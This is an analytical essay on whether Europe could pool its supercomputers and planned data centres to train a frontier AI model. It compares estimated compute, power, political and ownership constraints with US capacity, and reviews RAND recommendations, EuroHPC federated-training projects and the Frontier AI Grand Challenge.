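JUPITER's 24,000 H100e are about 20% of the European count, so a pool would do more than JUPITER only if the share of chips released, multiplied by the pool's efficiency, exceeded 20%. Epoch AI's estimate for low-communication training, in which sites exchange results only every few hundred steps, implies that a pool of eight sites would lose about a third of its computation. At that efficiency, owners would have to release almost 30% of Europe's chips to match JUPITER working full time on one model.

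Small machines may not be worth adding. LUMI would increase JUPITER's capacity by about 10%, but the same estimate implies a loss of about 13% for two sites, so the pair would achieve slightly less than JUPITER alone. The estimate comes from experiments with sites of equal size, and giving the smaller machine less weight should reduce the loss. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the loss grows with the number of sites and shrinks as models get larger. Fast dedicated fibre avoids most of the loss because it lets the sites train synchronously.

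American companies can also pool their chips, and they have more of them. The five largest American sites could together carry out a training run about forty times the size of Europe's. American developers also have room to add smaller sites. Epoch AI cites a study which found that American grids could supply 76 GW to new data centres that agreed to cut their demand for 22 hours a year. That is almost three times what the IEA expects all of Europe's data centres to have in 2030.

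### The same calculation for 2030

The 3.2 million H100e that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele project for Europe could complete a training run of 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about twelve times the size of Astra's. The 19.4 million they project for the United States could complete a run of 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same time.

How the European figure compares with the frontier depends on how fast the largest runs grow. If they keep growing fivefold a year from Astra's size, they will reach about 2.8 × 10²⁹ by the start of 2030, and Europe's whole stock could do 6% of that. If growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, matching the growth in chip sales, the largest run would be about 2.8 × 10²⁸ and Europe could do 60% of it. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong essay, projects runs of 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028, which is more than Europe's pool could do two years later.

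Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Completing a run of that size in 100 days would take 39 million H100e, twelve times the projected European stock, so even pooling all of Europe's planned chips would fall far short. With the chips likely to be on sale by then, the run would draw 12 to 16 GW, around half the data-centre capacity the IEA expects in Europe.

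### How many chips owners would release

Even companies that exist to build frontier models use most of their chips for work other than final training runs. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI probably uses less than a quarter of its capacity for those runs. European owners, whose chips serve industrial customers, universities and cloud users, would probably free up a smaller share of theirs for a pooled training run.

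The table applies different shares and losses to both regions. The 5% loss represents synchronous training over fast fibre, and the one-third loss represents low-communication training at eight sites.

| Chips released | Loss | Europe, 2026 | Europe, 2030 | United States, 2026 | United States, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 7.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Half | 5% | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10²⁸ |
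| A quarter | one third | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |
| A tenth | one third | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 6.6 × 10²⁷ |

If owners released a quarter of Europe's chips today, the pooled run would be slightly smaller than JUPITER's. The same share in 2030 would allow a run about twice the size of Astra's, more than three years after Astra.

The figures in the American columns are too low, because the RAND count misses most American chips and several American companies already have single sites larger than these pools. The same percentage is also harder to reach in Europe, because a pool there would need the agreement of many owners, while OpenAI can start a run without negotiating with its competitors.

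### Power

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect distributed training to substantially ease Europe's power bottleneck and make political coordination easier, but not to ease the bottleneck in the number of chips.

They argue that utilities commit power more readily to several small sites than to one site of several gigawatts, and that a developer can apply in several countries at once. According to Epoch AI, utilities prefer smaller sites because a utility that builds lines for one huge customer loses heavily if that customer goes bankrupt, but can more easily find new customers for smaller connections. In the United States, requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process.

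Applying for several sites at once reduces the risk of delay more than it reduces the average wait. If each of eight sites has an even chance of getting power within four years, a developer can expect about four to be connected by then, whereas a single large site would get either all of its power or none. To be fairly sure of eight connections, the developer would have to apply for about sixteen or more. Speculative applications of this kind have clogged Britain's queue, and Ofgem's proposed commitment fee would make them expensive.

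Smaller sites also lose efficiency unless fast fibre connects them. Europe's projected chip stock for 2030 would need up to 3.2 GW. Low-communication training would lose about a third of the computation if that load were split across eight 400 MW sites, and about half across 32 sites of 100 MW.

Spreading a training run across several sites eases power limits, but this matters most for runs that need more chips than Europe is likely to have available to any one developer. A run the size of Astra's needs about 250 MW, and Portugal's Sines campus should have almost that much by late 2027. Lack of power would force Europe to spread a run across sites only if the run needed several gigawatts. Pooling existing machines, however, needs no new grid connections.

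### Politics

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect governments to agree more easily if more of them host a site. They add that a distributed design makes it simpler to include countries outside the EU and that EuroHPC already provides a structure for running it.

The Gigafactory tender supports the first point but also shows its limits. EuroHPC interested at least 18 countries in a plan for seven sites, but the plan has been waiting for national budgets ever since. Spreading the chips across sites settles the argument over location, but a pooled run also requires every host to clear its machine for the same 100 days. Gigafactory operators promise public users an undivided block of chips only when they can manage it.

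Including non-EU countries would make the pool noticeably larger. Switzerland's Alps and Britain's Isambard-AI together have about 15,000 chips of the type used in JUPITER. Measured in H100e, that is more than Leonardo, LUMI and Spain's MareNostrum 5 combined. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies around the world pool computing, talent and data. It puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15% and the EU at 5%. On these figures, a coalition of every country except the United States and China would have at most twice the EU's capacity and less than a seventh of America's.

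### What RAND recommends

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele want European institutions to prepare for distributed training now, before anyone has decided on a run. On infrastructure, they recommend that:

- the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, assess spare grid capacity together with the Commission's energy department
- the Commission's digital department assess cross-border fibre
- the EU publish a European AI Infrastructure Reference and make it easier to connect AI sites to the main fibre networks
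- the EU's AI Office follow progress in distributed training

They also want faster and more uniform permits and grid connections, a set of sites approved in advance, and clear rules on how data protection and sovereignty law apply to training data that crosses borders within the EU. They suggest setting those rules through the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Act's acceleration zones would already bring some of the permit changes, but too late for most sites due to open by 2030.

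The fibre recommendation looks like the best value. At Epoch AI's price of about $60,000 per kilometre to buy and bury the fibre, a 5,000 km ring through Europe would cost around $300 million, roughly 1% of the planned spending on Gigafactories. The ring would let large sites train synchronously, avoiding a loss of computation worth far more than the cable. Using existing fibre could reduce the cost, and the proposed assessment would be used to locate it.

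None of these measures would make an owner release chips. *Federated Coordination for European AI Infrastructure*, a proposal on Futurium, the Commission's policy discussion platform, comes closer. It proposes a common operator that would allocate work across EuroHPC's supercomputers, the AI Factories and national clusters, while each country kept ownership of its machines. The proposal warns that demand will probably exceed supply between 2026 and 2028, and that countries would then tend to keep their capacity for themselves.

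### EuroHPC's federated training projects

EuroHPC has given computing time to two projects that aim to train one model across different European machines. Both use SYNNQ Pulse, a system for managing training on scattered computers, and are stages of a planned model family called EURO STACK.

| | 27-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Leonardo | LUMI |
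| Computing time | 600,000 node-hours | 800,000 node-hours |
| Start of three-month allocation | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| Approximate computation at 30% utilisation | 8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A node-hour is one server working for an hour, and the servers in both machines have four AI chips each. The larger allocation is roughly an eighth of LUMI for three months. It would supply about 1/400 of the computation used to train Grok 4.

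EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* describes a design in which software cuts the training text into pieces of about 10 million tokens and matches each piece to a suitable machine. The machine trains its copy of the model on that piece five times and sends back the updated copy, without the text. A central program discards suspicious copies and averages the rest into the model for the next round, giving late ones less weight.

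Some of the plan's figures are hard to reconcile. It allows two to five chip-hours per piece of text. Training 27 billion parameters on 50 million tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An H100 running in 8-bit at 30% utilisation could do that in about four hours, but one of Leonardo's older chips would need about a day.

EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept*, which describes the larger project, names the University of Turin as a partner. Each project's allocation was on a single supercomputer, so neither project shows that EuroHPC can reserve several machines for one model at the same time. Both descriptions end with the claim that the project "proves" the approach, but they cover planned work and expected products and include no measurements of model quality or speed.

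EuroHPC JU's *Cross-Facility Federated Learning* describes another project, which aims to let universities and small companies pretrain language models on public machines that none of them could fill alone. The best measured evidence on that idea is still the October 2026 run across three supercomputers, which produced a clearly worse model than training at one site.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

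The EU's most ambitious model project depends much less on pooling. In February 2026 the Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. In June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model is meant to cover all 24 official EU languages and perform at the global frontier.

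A private company under EU control had to lead each bid, and applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters, according to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). The winner must publish the model's weights.

The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, on one or more supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, 2026). JUPITER, Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5 together have about 35,000 H100e, so 2.5% is around 900. Over a year at 30% utilisation, 900 H100e would do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of Grok 4's computation and less than a seventieth of the higher estimate for Astra.

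That is enough to train a model of the required size if it is a mixture of experts, which the competition encourages. Training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter in use. A model that used a tenth of its 400 billion parameters for each token could train on about 70 trillion tokens, more than twice the roughly 30 trillion Meta used for its larger Llama 4 Behemoth. But parameter count is a poor measure of whether a model is at the frontier, and the allocation gives no reason to think that EUROPA can match the best models of 2026 without much better methods.

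The 2.5% is also the clearest sign of how much compute European institutions will release for a single model, because the EU offered it for its flagship project. It is a quarter of the lowest share in the table of pooled runs.

### EuroMesh

smashini (2026), in *Can Europe train a frontier AI model on the compute it owns?*, published a software model called EuroMesh that compares Europe's public supercomputers with new gigawatt data centres. It combines a list of EuroHPC machines with data on grid waiting times, then estimates how efficiently the machines could train together, how soon the capacity would be available and which regions could take part. It concludes that linking existing machines is better than waiting for grid power.

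EuroMesh assumes that low-communication training will keep working at a scale nobody has tried. Its 52 automated tests can show that the code works as intended, but they can't confirm that assumption.

The argument for pooling is sound on timing, because a supercomputer that is already running is available years before a campus still waiting for its connection. It is much weaker on size. If pooling caused no loss of performance, EuroHPC's four largest AI machines could do about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, around a seventh of Astra's computation. With the loss that Epoch AI's estimate implies for four sites, they would do only about an eighth more than JUPITER alone, and every researcher using the four machines would have to stop work for more than three months.

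### Different chips and different owners

Europe's public machines use chips from two makers and several generations. Nvidia and AMD chips need different software, so developers have to prepare and test the training program for both. The chips in Google's mixed-hardware test differed in speed by at most 18%, while one of JUPITER's chips is about five times as fast as one of LUMI's at 8-bit precision. SYNNQ Pulse handles differences in speed and memory by giving each machine work that suits it. Even so, the slower machines add little computing power and still have to store and exchange the whole model.

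Ownership is a harder problem. Google's site at Waltham Cross probably has 50,000 to 60,000 H100e, but Google has its own models to train and might not contribute these chips. If the RAND count includes them, a pool without them would have only 63,000 to 73,000 H100e and could do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. American law could also restrict Europeans' use of chips they rent from American companies. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to US technology, according to The Future Society.

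Existing users would lose access for the length of the run. Deutsche Telekom has sold out its Munich cluster, and researchers depend on EuroHPC's machines for work unrelated to language models. Compensation would cost about $210 million, less than 1% of the Gigafactory budget, if 123,000 H100e were priced for 100 days at the running cost estimated for a new 100,000-chip site. The larger difficulty is that the customers have contracts, and many could not simply move their work elsewhere for three months.

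A European developer with that much money could more easily rent one large cluster from an American company. Anthropic, for example, rented Colossus 1, whose 300,000 H100e are more than twice the entire European count. Pooling makes sense mainly for a developer that insists on chips under European control, and much of the European stock would not meet that requirement.

### Data rules and security

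The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carry systemic risk, so their developers must also evaluate and document them and deal with the AI Office. Every pooled run in the table would exceed that threshold, and EUROPA's model probably will too.

Training at several sites can make some data rules easier to follow, because hospitals or public bodies can keep their records on site and send only changes to the model. AI World's *EU AI development as a federated design problem* (2026) cites research in favour of this approach. It also cites work by largely the same researchers, which finds that the participants and the operator of the central server then share legal responsibility. Badly designed projects leave it unclear who is responsible for what. The advantage is smaller for a frontier model, which learns mostly from public text. If a developer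 can legally use that text at all, it can also copy it to each site.

A thief could steal the model from any site that trains a full copy, so eight sites mean eight sets of staff, networks and buildings to protect. Public supercomputers are poorly suited to holding such a model because thousands of outside researchers have accounts on them. SYNNQ Pulse's plan encrypts the training text and requires participants to sign an agreement on handling it, but a machine has to decrypt the model's parameters to train them.

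A compromised site could also damage the model by sending back corrupted updates, which averaging would spread to the other sites. The plan's filter for unusual results is a reasonable defence, but it has to distinguish an attack from an uncompromised site whose data differs, such as one training mostly on Estonian or Maltese.
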